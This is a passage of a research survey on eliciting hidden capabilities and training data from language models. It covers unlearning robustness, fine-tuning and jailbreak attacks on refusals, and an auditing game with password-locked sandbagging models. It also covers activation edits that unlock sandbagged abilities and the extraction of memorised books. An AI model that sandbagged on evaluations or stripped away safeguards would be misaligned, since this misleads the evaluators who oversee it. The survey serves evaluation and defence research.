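| Representation rerouting | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 |
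| Representation noising | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Representation misdirection (RMU) | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| Erasure of language memory | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| Tamper attack resistance | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 |

The last method in the table resisted the attacks best, but the resulting model struggled to write fluent text. For the other seven methods, the best input attack brought models to between 4% and 31% of the original above-chance score, and the best tampering attack brought them to between 71% and 102%. The fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 training steps, and a single step raised the score by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods.

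Tampering outperformed the prompts even though it needed less computing power than the leading prompt searches. Two of the five input attacks used the model's gradients, so using white-box access to search for prompts was less effective than changing the model.

However, Che and colleagues required each attack to work on any question. This rules out prompts that simply force the right answer, but also prompts that an attacker adapts to each question. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) describes recovering some unlearned knowledge by emphasising the important words of a question, about twice as much as by sampling the model's answers at random. The gap between prompts and tampering is therefore probably somewhat smaller than in the table, though prompts would have to recover much more to match tampering.

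### Predicting prompts that nobody has tried

People who use a closed model through a chat window can't tamper with it, but Che and colleagues argue that its score after tampering is still relevant to these users because it gives information about prompts that nobody has found yet. They compare this to testing a building under heavier loads than it will ever carry.

For each model, the researchers compared the better of two fine-tuning attacks with the best of the five input attacks. Fine-tuning did at least as well on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, then supplied its own prompt attacks, which most of the team could not see. Fine-tuning matched or beat these on 60 of the 65 models.

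A fine-tuning result is therefore a rough upper limit on what prompts will extract. The institute's prompts exceeded it on five models, and it can also be far too high. On the rerouted model, tampering reached 0.66, while no prompt in the main tests got past 0.28. A developer who used 0.66 as a forecast for a closed model would probably overestimate the danger, but relying on 0.28 would mean assuming that nobody will find a better prompt.

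Milder tampering was more useful for predicting which models were vulnerable to input attacks. The success rates of disturbing the activations, deleting weights and fine-tuning on unrelated text all correlated positively with those of input attacks. Che and colleagues also tried to predict a model's worst result under input attacks from its results under other attacks. With four predictors, the correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.77 when they used only input attacks and 0.83 when they could include tampering. The share of variation explained (the square of the correlation) rose from 59% to 69%, a useful but modest increase.

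The 65 models also provide less evidence than 65 independently trained models would, because 64 are snapshots from just eight training runs and all 65 come from one base model. In a parallel experiment on nine models with different refusal training, fine-tuning again tended to beat prompts, but nine models were too few to show a reliable correlation.

### Recovering an ability or teaching it

The fine-tuning attacks used biology papers, so they might have taught the models some biology or test-taking strategies instead of recovering what the models already knew. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio. A model could therefore rise from 25% to 46% by learning this shortcut alone, but not to 66%.

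Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, devised a neat way to separate recovery from teaching. They applied unlearning to a set of facts, retrained the model on four fifths of them, and tested it on the rest. They chose facts that don't help anyone guess the others. Learning when one historical event happened, for instance, says almost nothing about whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If the untrained facts come back too, the model must have kept them. Deeb and Roger measured

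recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

with both accuracies taken on the untrained facts. For knowledge that the model had acquired in its original training, the rate was at least 88% for all three unlearning methods they tested. This formula doesn't subtract lucky guesses, so it is a little flattering. If the original model scored 75%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 66%, or 82% of the above-chance score. Most of the knowledge was still there in either case.

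One test of this retraining method used invented people with random birth years. A model that had never seen these birthdays was trained on four fifths of them and reached at most 31.2% accuracy on the rest, compared with 25% expected from guessing, so retraining had taught it very little about the others. The test also included a model known to be hiding birthdays. The facts had been put into the first half of its layers, and only the second half had been trained to suppress them. Retraining raised its accuracy on the hidden birthdays from 35% to 83%.

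A negative result is harder to interpret. When Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a model on the birthdays and then applied unlearning across the whole network, two of the three methods left a recovery rate below 35%. Unlearning may have removed the facts, since knowledge added by fine-tuning could be shallow and easy to remove. But Deeb and Roger acknowledge that their test could fail if each hidden fact were stored in a different place. The test also can't easily cover skills such as programming, because nobody can divide a skill into independent pieces and train on only some of them.

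#### Retraining on unrelated text

Another control is to retrain on text that doesn't contain the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned models on Wikipedia articles, and representation rerouting (which they call circuit breaking) quickly stopped working. Wikipedia contains some biology, which could have taught the models what they were missing, but O'Brien and colleagues also gave the same training to models that had never learned the hazardous material. Those models did not improve, so the text had evidently weakened the suppression without supplying the knowledge.

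*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) examined how unrelated training can restore unlearned knowledge in networks whose knowledge consists of logical clauses. The measurements favoured the explanation that later training specifically reverses the unlearning, rather than that unlearning is so shallow that almost any small random change to the weights undoes it. During later training, the weights consistently moved along the same line as they had during unlearning, which random drift would not produce.

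The form of the training text may matter more than its subject. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), retraining on sentences in the same format as the forgotten text restored the forgotten information even though they were about other people, while sentences about the same people in a different format did not. This conflicts with an earlier benchmark, in which topic was the main factor. An inspector who retrains a model on the right subject in the wrong format might therefore miss a suppressed ability.

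#### Models that never learned

The models that resisted the Wikipedia training came from the main experiment in *Deep Ignorance*, in which O'Brien and colleagues removed documents about hazardous biology from the data and trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, which was about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. They also substantially resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the missing material, whereas earlier safeguards had failed within a few hundred steps.

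Deeb and Roger point out that the number of steps a model needs to relearn something means little without knowing how many it would have needed to learn it for the first time. The filtered models and Lee and colleagues' English-only model provide that comparison, which makes a quick recovery easier to interpret.

Unlearned models don't always recover an ability much faster than filtered ones. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) compared the two using models with 1.8 billion weights. A model trained on data with the unwanted material removed token by token needed 13 times as much retraining as the unlearned model, but one trained on data with whole documents removed needed only 1.5 times as much. The paper also reports that the gap between unlearning and filtering widens as models grow. Few inspectors could make this comparison for a leading model, because it requires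 training a second model from scratch. Retraining a model on some facts and testing it on other, independent ones takes far fewer resources and gives a clearer result.

The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data still did well on hazardous questions when the prompt included a passage with the answer. So even when retraining shows that knowledge is absent from the weights, a model with a search tool may still be able to find and use it.

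#### Whether the retrained model is still the same model

*Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* raises the more basic objection that changing the weights produces a new model, so the result isn't about the old one. This is a fair point about behaviour, since the original model will not answer the questions and its users may never see the recovered answers. It is less convincing against claims about what the original model contained, because if the retraining data could not have supplied the answers, they must have come from the original weights.

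Inspectors may also be able to predict, without retraining a model, how quickly it would recover forgotten knowledge. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) measured how accessible forgotten knowledge remained inside unlearned models, then retrained them. Models in which the knowledge was more accessible needed fewer steps to recover it (rank correlation −0.70). The measure did not predict which individual facts would return, so it can help rank models by how fragile their unlearning is, but not identify what they still know.

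### A game with sandbagging models

The poor performance of unlearned models, like that of honest ones, doesn't depend on the circumstances. The sandbagging models of Taylor and colleagues performed poorly in some conditions but showed their full ability when given a password, which let the organisers prove that the ability was there. One team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models, two sandbagging and three harmless, and another team had to tell them apart without the password.

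In the first phase, the evaluators had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and use probes trained to detect deception, but they could not train the models. In the second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune the models. To count as correct, they had to be at least 90% confident that a sandbagger was sandbagging and at most 50% confident that a harmless model was.

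| Model | Truth | Confidence in sandbagging, phase 1 | Confidence in sandbagging, phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% (wrong) | 96% (right) |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% (right) | 49% (wrong) |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% (wrong) | 49% (right) |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% (wrong) | 92% (wrong) |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% (wrong) | 95% (wrong) |

The evaluators judged one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Tossing a coin for each model would have got two or three right. After the first phase, they wrote that Cedar was the only model fit for release. Prompting had misled them, because many prompts improved harmless models at least as much as Cedar. The probes had correctly flagged Cedar, but they also gave signals for harmless models, and the evaluators did not trust them enough to act on them.

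Fine-tuning restored performance much better than the final score suggests. The evaluators repeatedly trained a suspected model on one example of another AI model solving a test problem. This fully restored Cedar's performance. They ran out of time to do the same for Oak on the only task where it sandbagged, a set of computer security exercises. Training Oak on other tasks had not improved its performance on the exercises, so they had become less suspicious of it. Taylor and colleagues later trained Oak on an example from the exercises, and its score rose by about 35 percentage points.

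However, Oak's password had raised that score by only 13 points, so over half of the improvement went beyond what the model had been hiding. Honest models improved too. One example raised Baobab's score by 10 points on a set of difficult science questions, and the evaluators took this as evidence of sandbagging. At noughts and crosses, most models rose to nearly 100% after seeing a single game. Their opponent always played the same moves, so the example taught them a way to win that they could copy.

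An improvement after retraining can therefore mean that a model was hiding an ability, that it needed help with the format, or that it learned something new. The distinction matters a lot to an inspector checking for deception, but less to one who only wants to know how dangerous the model could be, because a model that becomes dangerous after one example deserves caution whatever the cause. Taylor and colleagues accordingly recommend that developers routinely train models on examples of the test itself to remove any sandbagging, without first trying to prove that it exists.

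Recovering withheld abilities through training depends on having correct examples of the right task. Training Cedar on one task often restored its performance on others, but training Oak on other tasks did not reduce its narrower sandbagging. Training the models to stop refusing requests helped neither. Open-ended work such as research may have no correct examples to train on. Taylor and colleagues also warn that password-locked models may be easier to restore than a model that sandbags for reasons of its own. Such a model might perform well during training and sandbag again afterwards. The final game had only two sandbaggers, both made from Llama 3.3 70B, so its results can't provide reliable success rates.

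### Editing activations instead of retraining

If an inspector could unlock an ability without training the model on anything, there would be much less reason to suspect that the inspector had taught it. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, did this by editing activations. They recorded a model's activations while it was answering honestly and while it was sandbagging, and found the direction v that separates the two. At a few chosen layers, they then replaced each activation h with

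h − (h · v)v + tv

where v has length 1 and t is the typical honest value along that direction. The first two terms remove whatever the activation had along v, and the last puts in the honest value. Ordinary steering adds a fixed push, which may be too small. In one model, accuracy stayed low until the value had moved about 61% of the way from sandbagging to honest, and then it jumped. This probably explains why earlier researchers had concluded that steering could not unlock such models.

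The edit recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden performance in eleven password-locked models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion weights, matching the recovery from fine-tuning. Using a random direction for the edit recovered nothing. The edit is the same for every question, so it can't supply the answers. The edit also worked when Le and colleagues took the direction from school science questions and tested the model on hazardous knowledge.

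An inspector would have trouble getting the honest activations. Le and colleagues got them from password-locked models by supplying the password, which an inspector wouldn't know. A direction taken from one kind of sandbagging did not work on another, so an inspector couldn't rely on one prepared in advance on a practice model. The edit also failed on circuit-broken models, although fine-tuning had largely reversed the same kind of training in Che and colleagues' experiments.

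In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tried switching off attention heads, the units that move information between positions in the text. They measured how closely each head's activity followed that of related heads, and found that these links weakened when models sandbagged. In all four models they tested, switching off the heads that had lost the most links recovered more performance than switching off the same number at random. Switching off these heads lowered accuracy under honest instructions by at most 1.25 percentage points. This method also needs a recording of honest behaviour for comparison.

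Niyigaba and colleagues also used these measurements to improve existing methods that recover abilities by prompting or by changing the weights. Those methods had therefore not recovered everything on their own.

### How easily current models lose their refusals

Refusal is the most common way for a released model to withhold an ability, and fine-tuning removes it reliably. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models using nine kinds of tampering, with about 40 settings for each. It scored responses to harmful requests from 0 to 1 according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. It counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test.

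For each of the 21 models, at least one attack raised the harmfulness score above 0.74. Five of the models were versions of Llama 3 with special defences against tampering or jailbreaks, and these did little better than the rest. The most resistant had a highest harmfulness score 0.12 below the undefended model's, but its general knowledge score had fallen from about 0.45 to 0.18 before any attack. Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences to three base models themselves and found none that withstood all the attacks while keeping the model useful. Most of the models had 8 billion weights or fewer, but a smaller set of tests on models with 32 billion and 70 billion weights gave harmfulness scores of 0.86 to 0.93.

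The limit on lost knowledge matters because tampering can make a model both compliant and incompetent. Without the limit, one attack on Alibaba's Qwen3-8B produced answers that scored as harmful while the model's score on general knowledge fell from 59% to 18%. Even with the limit, the harmfulness score doesn't check whether dangerous instructions would work. TamperBench shows that developers can't rely on refusals to survive tampering, which is a serious concern for models with public weights. It doesn't measure how much dangerous knowledge the models had been withholding, and Hossain and colleagues excluded models trained on filtered data.

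### Fine-tuning without seeing the weights

An inspector could get most of the evidence that retraining provides through a developer's fine-tuning service, without access to the weights. This includes the evidence from the single-example test in the sandbagging game, Deeb and Roger's test with independent facts, and O'Brien and colleagues' control with unrelated text. Fine-tuning through such services has already exposed weaknesses in closed models. For example, Che and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which ten training examples were enough to get past GPT-3.5's safety training.

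An inspector would need the weights, or an interface that gives deeper access, to edit activations, switch off attention heads or delete weights. These methods can help rule out the possibility that an experiment taught the model the ability, and they include some of Che and colleagues' better predictors. But the largest recoveries in these experiments came from fine-tuning, or from edits that did no better. The experiments therefore support changing a model during inspection much more strongly than they support giving inspectors its weights.

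A commercial fine-tuning service may still be poorly suited to inspection. Providers screen uploaded examples for harmful content, which could block a test of dangerous knowledge. Hossain and colleagues also describe defences that providers can use during fine-tuning, such as mixing in safety examples, or afterwards, to repair the model's safeguards. These defences are sensible for ordinary customers, but they could restore the suppression that an inspector is trying to remove. The inspector would need the developer to switch them off and a way to confirm that they were off.

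## Sensitive training data stored in the weights

When developers try to remove knowledge from a model, it often stays in the weights, and the same can happen with names, addresses and copyrighted text. Nobody can search a model's file for a phone number, because each training example slightly changes many weights, which also reflect many other examples. But a tester can sometimes use the model to regenerate a training record, or to judge whether training included it.

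How much of its training data a model can store depends partly on the size of the training set. Morris, Yin and colleagues point out in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) that a model with a trillion weights takes up about 2 terabytes, while a fine-tuning set may take up less than 1 gigabyte. The model may not have room for all the text from its main training, but it can easily memorise the fine-tuning set.

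People who say that weights "contain" data may mean any of these:

- **Verbatim extraction:** a tester gets the model to write out a passage from its training text.
- **Membership inference:** a tester who already has a record works out whether training included it.
- **Recovery of deleted facts:** a developer edits a model to remove a fact, and a tester gets it back.
- **Reconstruction:** a tester works back from the weights to the training set as a whole, or to a summary such as the share of text from each source.

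Membership inference tests whether a particular record was in a model's training data. The answer can be sensitive in itself. If a hospital trained a model on its cancer patients, knowing that someone's record was in the data reveals a diagnosis. More often, researchers use membership inference as a convenient measure of how much a model leaks.

### Books from a chat window

Verbatim extraction needs the least access. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, gave open models 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that each model would continue with exactly the next 50. This is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens:

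q = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

To have a 50% chance of generating a 50-token passage exactly, a model must give each correct token a probability of nearly 99% on average. It is very unlikely to do that unless it has memorised the passage. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B reached this level on about 42% of the first Harry Potter book, but even the largest models had not memorised most of the books in the study.

This calculation needs output probabilities but no other access to the model's internals. A tester who sees only text can sample repeatedly instead. If each attempt has probability q of reproducing a passage exactly, the chance of at least one exact match in n attempts is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. When q is 0.1%, about 700 attempts give an even chance of a match.

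In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models using only prompts and the models' text output. They gave each model the opening of a book and then repeatedly asked for more. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8% of the first Harry Potter book almost word for word, and xAI's Grok 3 reproduced 70.3%, both without a jailbreak. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet needed a jailbreak but then reproduced 95.8%. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reproduced 4.0% before refusing to continue.

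Access to Claude's weights could have added about four percentage points at most. A very famous book is the easiest case because copies and quotations of it are all over the internet. White-box access might help more with text that a model has memorised poorly. Even so, given these results, any claim that finding memorised text requires the weights needs strong evidence.

### The argument that the loss is enough

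Researchers have argued most directly about the value of weights for membership inference, which tests whether a record was in a model's training data. The argument concerns the model's loss on the record, which measures how badly the model predicts it. For text, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to it. Models usually have lower losses on records they were trained on, so the simplest test flags a record as training data if its loss is below some threshold.

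Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019), in *White-box vs Black-box*, derived the best possible test under an assumption about training. They treated training as a random process that is more likely to produce weights with a low total loss:

probability of weights θ ∝ exp(−total loss of θ on the training records ÷ T)

T sets how random the process is, and ℓ(θ, z) is the loss of the weights θ on a record z. Under this assumption, adding z to the training set multiplies the probability of θ by exp(−ℓ(θ, z) ÷ T) and by a constant that is the same for every θ. Two sets of weights with the same loss on z are therefore equally good evidence that z was in the training set, even if they differ in other ways.

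For an attacker who knows the other training records, the best estimate is

P(z was in the training set) = σ((τ(z) − ℓ(θ, z)) ÷ T + log(λ ÷ (1 − λ)))

Here σ(u) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᵘ), which turns any number into a probability, λ is the share of candidate records that were in the training set, and τ(z) is the typical loss on z among models trained without it. An attacker who doesn't know the other training records averages this estimate over the possible sets of them. Suppose λ is 0.5, T is 1, τ(z) is 3, and this model's loss on z is 1. The estimate is then σ(2), or 88%.

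The τ(z) term matters because some records are easy for every model to predict. A model may predict a common nursery rhyme well whether or not a particular copy was in its training data. Attackers can estimate τ(z) by training other models on similar data, which takes computing power but doesn't require the suspect model's weights. Sablayrolles and colleagues concluded that white-box access gives an attacker no advantage. Their "black-box" attacker sees the loss, however, and computing a language model's loss requires its output probabilities as well as text.

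### Where that argument fails

*Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?* (Suri, Zhang and Evans, 2024) showed that the assumption doesn't hold for stochastic gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks on small random batches of examples. The 2019 formula suits a procedure that takes steps shrinking towards zero and adds specially designed random noise. Ordinary training takes larger steps, and its noise comes from the choice of batches. This noise depends on how sharply the loss curves in each direction, so training may be more likely to produce one set of weights than another with the same loss.

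Suri and colleagues made their own assumptions. The loss must be roughly bowl-shaped near the point where training ends, and the weights must have settled into a steady jitter around it. Removing one record must not change the shape of the bowl or its lowest loss. The best test then depends on a score that is approximately

ℓ(θ, z) ÷ (1 + μ) − (I₁ + I₂) ÷ η

I₁ ≈ ‖H⁻¹g‖² ÷ n

I₂ ≈ 2(H⁻¹G) · (H⁻¹g)

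The step size is η, μ is the momentum (how much of each step carries over into the next), and n is the number of training records. The gradient of the loss on z is g, and G is the gradient from the other training records. The Hessian, H, is a matrix that describes how the gradient changes as the weights change. H⁻¹g estimates how training on z would have changed the weights. I₁ measures the size of that effect, and I₂ measures how well it aligns with the effect of the other records. Two further terms are usually tiny.

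An attacker can't calculate these quantities from the loss on z alone, so the best possible attack needs the weights. It also needs details of the training procedure. Suri and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't determine how much better this attack is than the best one without weights. The theorem's assumptions may fit large language models poorly, since developers don't usually train them until the weights settle.

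### The measured gain

To measure the advantage in practice, Suri and colleagues turned the score into an "inverse Hessian attack" and tested it on small classifiers. The main comparison was with LiRA, a strong black-box method that compares the model's loss on a record with the losses of 127 reference models, about half of them trained on that record. The table gives each method's AUC (0.5 is no better than guessing) and the share of training records it correctly identifies at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

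| Data | LiRA, AUC | White-box attack, AUC | LiRA, caught | White-box attack, caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping records | 0.644 | 0.703 | 0.98% | 7.52% |
| Handwritten digits, odd or even | 0.568 | 0.542 | 0.63% | 0.51% |
| Pictures of clothing | 0.578 | 0.594 | 0.63% | 0.89% |

Accusing a company of training on someone's data requires a low false-alarm rate. At such a rate, the white-box attack identified over seven times as many shopping records. It gained little on clothing and did worse than LiRA on digits. The digit result fits the theory poorly, because Suri and colleagues had chosen that task as one likely to satisfy their assumption about the shape of the loss.

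The white-box attacker also had a big advantage besides the weights. The attack requires every other record in the training set, and its performance drops severely without them. To separate the two advantages, Suri and colleagues gave the same information to a black-box attack on a smaller version of the shopping data. That attack had an AUC of 0.737, compared with 0.791 for the white-box attack. However, LiRA reached 0.767 without the extra information, so the informed black-box attack evidently used it poorly. The fairest estimate of the gain from the weights on that data is probably closer to 0.02 than to 0.05.

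There is better evidence that the weights provide different information. At a false-alarm rate of about 30%, LiRA and the white-box attack each identified roughly 65% of the training records, but their results matched on only 44% of all the training records. Two independent tests with those hit rates would match on about 54%. An auditor with access to the weights could therefore use both methods to find records that either alone would miss.

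The attack is hard to scale up because H has one row and one column for every weight, or about 7 × 10¹⁶ entries for a model with 270 million weights. An approximation avoids storing H and works almost as well, but it took 85 seconds per record even on these tiny networks. A developer auditing its own small model could still benefit from the attack, because the developer already has the training records and wouldn't need to set data aside to train reference models.

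### Detecting training text by retraining

Yin, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction*, found a way to use the weights of much larger language models. They retrain the suspect model to reconstruct candidate texts, expecting it to improve faster on texts it has seen before. The attack splits each candidate into a beginning and an ending, then repeats three steps:

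1. The model writes several continuations of the beginning.
2. A program compares each continuation with the true ending and with endings from other candidates, and takes the best match as a reward.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights to make highly rewarded continuations more likely.

After this training, the model writes new continuations, and texts whose endings it reconstructs well count as probable training data. Including the wrong endings makes the reward less informative, so the model is less likely to learn the right ending from the attack itself. A second version also uses the model's original output probabilities to set the weight of the true ending. Ordinary fine-tuning on the candidates didn't work, and detection got worse as training continued.

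The table compares the second version with sampling continuations, a black-box method, and with the best of five tests based on output probabilities. The figures are AUCs as percentages, for models with 7 or 8 billion weights.

| Candidate texts | Sampling | Best test from probabilities | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 73.6 | 63.3 | 78.4 |
| Wikipedia, hard version | 54.3 | 50.6 | 60.6 |
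| Scientific papers | 81.5 | 71.1 | 92.4 |
| Olympiad mathematics | 59.5 | 70.3 | 70.5 |
| AIME, a US mathematics contest | 72.7 | 78.3 | 85.9 |
| Multilingual instructions | 61.3 | 68.0 | 66.5 |
| Chatbot conversations | 56.9 | 66.2 | 65.6 |

Retraining beat sampling on every set, but its advantage over the best rival method almost disappears in three of the last four rows. In those three, the rival method compared the suspect model's loss with that of a related reference model, much as Sablayrolles and colleagues' theory recommends. No suitable reference model was available for the first three rows, so some of the benefit of changing the weights may come from making up for the lack of this comparison.

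The dates of the texts also complicate these results. In the tests on books, scientific papers and AIME problems, the texts outside the training set were newer than those inside it, so a method could score well by detecting a text's age rather than whether the model had seen it. The hard Wikipedia set was meant to remove this clue, and the retraining attack scored only 60.6 on it. The Olympiad problems were split at random, and there the attack beat its best rival by 0.2 points. When Yin and colleagues paraphrased the Olympiad problems, the attack scored 68.5 against that rival's 60.1, so it may be more useful for detecting reworded copies.

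The attack scored an almost perfect 98.4, compared with 90.4 for sampling, on a model fine-tuned on reasoning texts from another model, DeepSeek-R1. The fine-tuning set contained only these texts, so the model had probably memorised them unusually well.

The retrained models also reproduced more of the original text, though the gain was sometimes small. With 32 attempts at each book passage, the best continuation contained 5.7% of the passage's short word sequences after retraining and 4.9% without it. On the DeepSeek-R1 texts, the figures were 48.6% and 34.9% with 16 attempts. A thief couldn't use this attack to discover unknown text, because calculating the reward requires the true ending. An author or benchmark designer could use it to check whether a model was trained on their work, and a developer could run it for them through a fine-tuning service that accepts custom rewards.

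### Facts that survive deletion

Someone who finds their address in a model's answers may ask the developer to remove it, and in some places may have a legal right to. Retraining the model without the address would be expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to edit a few weights instead. In *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) tested whether such edits really delete facts.

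The experiment used facts that GPT-J, an early open model, could already state, such as the country a place is in. For each fact, the researchers changed one weight matrix so that the model gave a meaningless answer, then tried to recover the original answer with 20 guesses. Allowing 20 guesses is reasonable for private data, because a phone number is poorly protected if an attacker can narrow it down to 20 candidates.

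The white-box attack used the logit lens to get token scores from the middle layers. The deleted answer's score often rose and then fell before the last layer, so the attackers listed the tokens whose scores changed most from one layer to the next. Their list included the deleted answer 38% of the time. The black-box attack automatically reworded the question and sampled the model's answers, recovering the deleted answer 29% of the time. With a single guess, the white-box attack still succeeded 18% of the time.

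Patil and colleagues then made the deletion more thorough by also flattening the token scores in the middle layers. This almost completely defeated the logit lens but barely reduced the success of the reworded questions. *Unlearning Sensitive Information in Multimodal LLMs* (Patil, Sung and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise with LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures. The most successful attack was a black-box one that changed both the picture and the question.

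| Model and deletion method | Recovered from hidden states | Recovered by changing the input |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, basic edit | 38% | 29% |
| GPT-J, edit that also flattens middle layers | 2.4% | 28% |
| LLaVA, basic edit | 30% | 45.5% |
| LLaVA, edit that also hides the answer in middle layers | 3.6% | 15.7% |

An inspector who relied on the logit lens would have approved the second GPT-J edit, even though rewording the question recovered more than a quarter of the facts. Inspectors with white-box access can also query the model, so they can use both methods, and a clean white-box result does not make black-box testing unnecessary.

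#### Better readers of hidden states

The logit lens is crude, and newer work trains a separate reader for each layer. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) did this with models that had gone through one of several unlearning methods. For each layer, they copied the part of the model that turns final activations into tokens, then trained the copy to answer questions from that layer's activations. They trained on 80% of the questions about the supposedly forgotten material and kept the rest for testing.

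The readers recovered information that the models' normal answers no longer contained. When asked what year the television presenter Paul O'Grady had hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish, the unlearned models answered 2004, 2001 or 2000, but readers attached to a late layer gave the correct year, 2005. The readers also recovered such information about invented authors and hazardous biology.

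Reisizadeh and colleagues also proved that a model can hide information from its output completely while keeping it in its activations. The last step turns each token's score sₖ into a probability:

probability of token k = exp(sₖ) ÷ (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + …)

Adding the same number to every score multiplies the top and bottom by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change. Suppose a fact shifts the activations along a direction v, and the last layer responds to v by raising every score equally. The fact then has no effect on the answer, but anyone who measures the activations along v can read it. If the last layer's response to v is equal for all tokens to within ε, the information in the output is at most

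ε² × (variance of the fact's effect along v)

This can be close to zero even when the activations clearly show the fact. Unlearning could therefore work by changing how the last layer responds, without changing the stored information.

The theorem shows that such hiding is possible, and the readers' results are evidence that it happens. But it is hard to tell how much information the readers found, because a reader trained on hundreds of related questions may learn to guess well. The best control would be to train readers on a model that was never trained on the material. Reisizadeh and colleagues instead compared their unlearned models with the original, which was trained on all of it.

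Black-box sampling is also a strong alternative to white-box inspection here. In the test with invented authors, Reisizadeh and colleagues scored the original model's normal answers at 26.7 out of 100 and those of the unlearned models, excluding any made with their own method, at 15.6 to 22.4. When they allowed each model 64 attempts at every question and counted only the best, the original scored 84.3 and the unlearned models 75.9 to 96.7, so by this measure repeated sampling undid most of the unlearning.

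However, one unlearned model scored higher than the original, and it can't have known more. Some of the score must come from lucky guesses or errors by the program that marked the answers. With 64 attempts, a model that picked at random from 30 plausible years each time would have an 89% chance of picking the right one at least once.

### Working back from a weight difference

An attacker who isn't looking for a particular record or fact may want to know what a model was trained on. Many developers publish both a base model and a fine-tuned one but keep the fine-tuning data secret. Morris and colleagues used the difference between the two models' weights to search public text for a substitute for the secret data.

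Their method looks for texts that would have pushed the base model towards the fine-tuned one. If u(x) is the change in the weights from a training step on text x, and Δ is the weight difference, the method chooses a set of texts to maximise

(u(x₁) + u(x₂) + …) · Δ

The method uses only the last layer's weights to save computing power. The records of training are missing, so it repeats the calculation at several points on the straight line between the two models. It adds texts to the set one at a time, taking into account those it has already chosen, because the texts with the highest individual scores tend to resemble each other. Training on those texts worked worse than training on a random selection.

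In one test, Morris and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-2 to sort news stories into four topics. Their method then chose 1,000 Wikipedia passages and used the fine-tuned model to label them. A new model trained on these passages sorted 80% of news stories correctly, compared with 66% for one trained on random passages and 88% for one trained on the real data. The chosen passages fell much further short of the real data on a task with 14 categories, where the figures were 60%, 40% and 88%.

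The chosen passages work as a substitute for the training data, but they include none of the original records and don't resemble them much. Their distance in meaning from the real news stories was 1.07, only slightly closer than the 1.11 for random passages. When Morris and colleagues mixed the real training data into the candidate pool, the results improved as its share rose, so the method may be able to pick out real training records that have leaked onto the internet.

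Choosing the most predictable texts sometimes worked about as well as Morris and colleagues' method, which uses the weights. They measured success by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options for each next token, so lower is better. On a Llama model with 1 billion weights, their method achieved 2.61 and the simpler one 2.63. The weights helped more on a 3-billion-weight model, where the scores were 2.30 and 2.76.

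Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, tried to recover only the proportions of different kinds of text in the fine-tuning data. They also placed artificial checkpoints between the base model and the fine-tuned one. At each checkpoint, they took sample texts of every kind and measured how strongly each text would pull the weights towards the final model:

m = −g · v ÷ ‖v‖

where g is the gradient for the text and v is the remaining distance to the final weights. Kinds of text that made up more of the training data should have higher average values of m. A small neural network, trained on models with known mixtures, then converted these averages into proportions.

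WARP's estimates for BERT, an older language model, were off by 4.6 percentage points on average. A method that used only how much fine-tuning had reduced the loss on each sample was off by 6.3 points, and guessing equal shares was off by 15.4. For a small GPT-2, the errors were 10.4, 14.1 and 15.4 points, respectively. However, the loss-based method was more accurate on two of the four datasets for each model. Without the extra neural network, WARP did worse than the loss-based method on BERT.

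The "kinds of text" in these experiments were categories within one dataset, such as one-star and five-star reviews, and each model was fine-tuned on 5,000 examples. It would be far harder to estimate how much of a modern model's training data came from books, code or private messages. Huang and colleagues leave large models with several stages of training to future work.

### What an extraction rate can establish

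A long exact match is convincing evidence that a model has stored a passage, but it doesn't show whether the model learned it from the book itself, a pirated copy or many quotations. Yin and colleagues deliberately count paraphrases as training data in some of their tests. This makes sense for checking whether a benchmark has leaked, but less sense for deciding whether a company copied a particular file.

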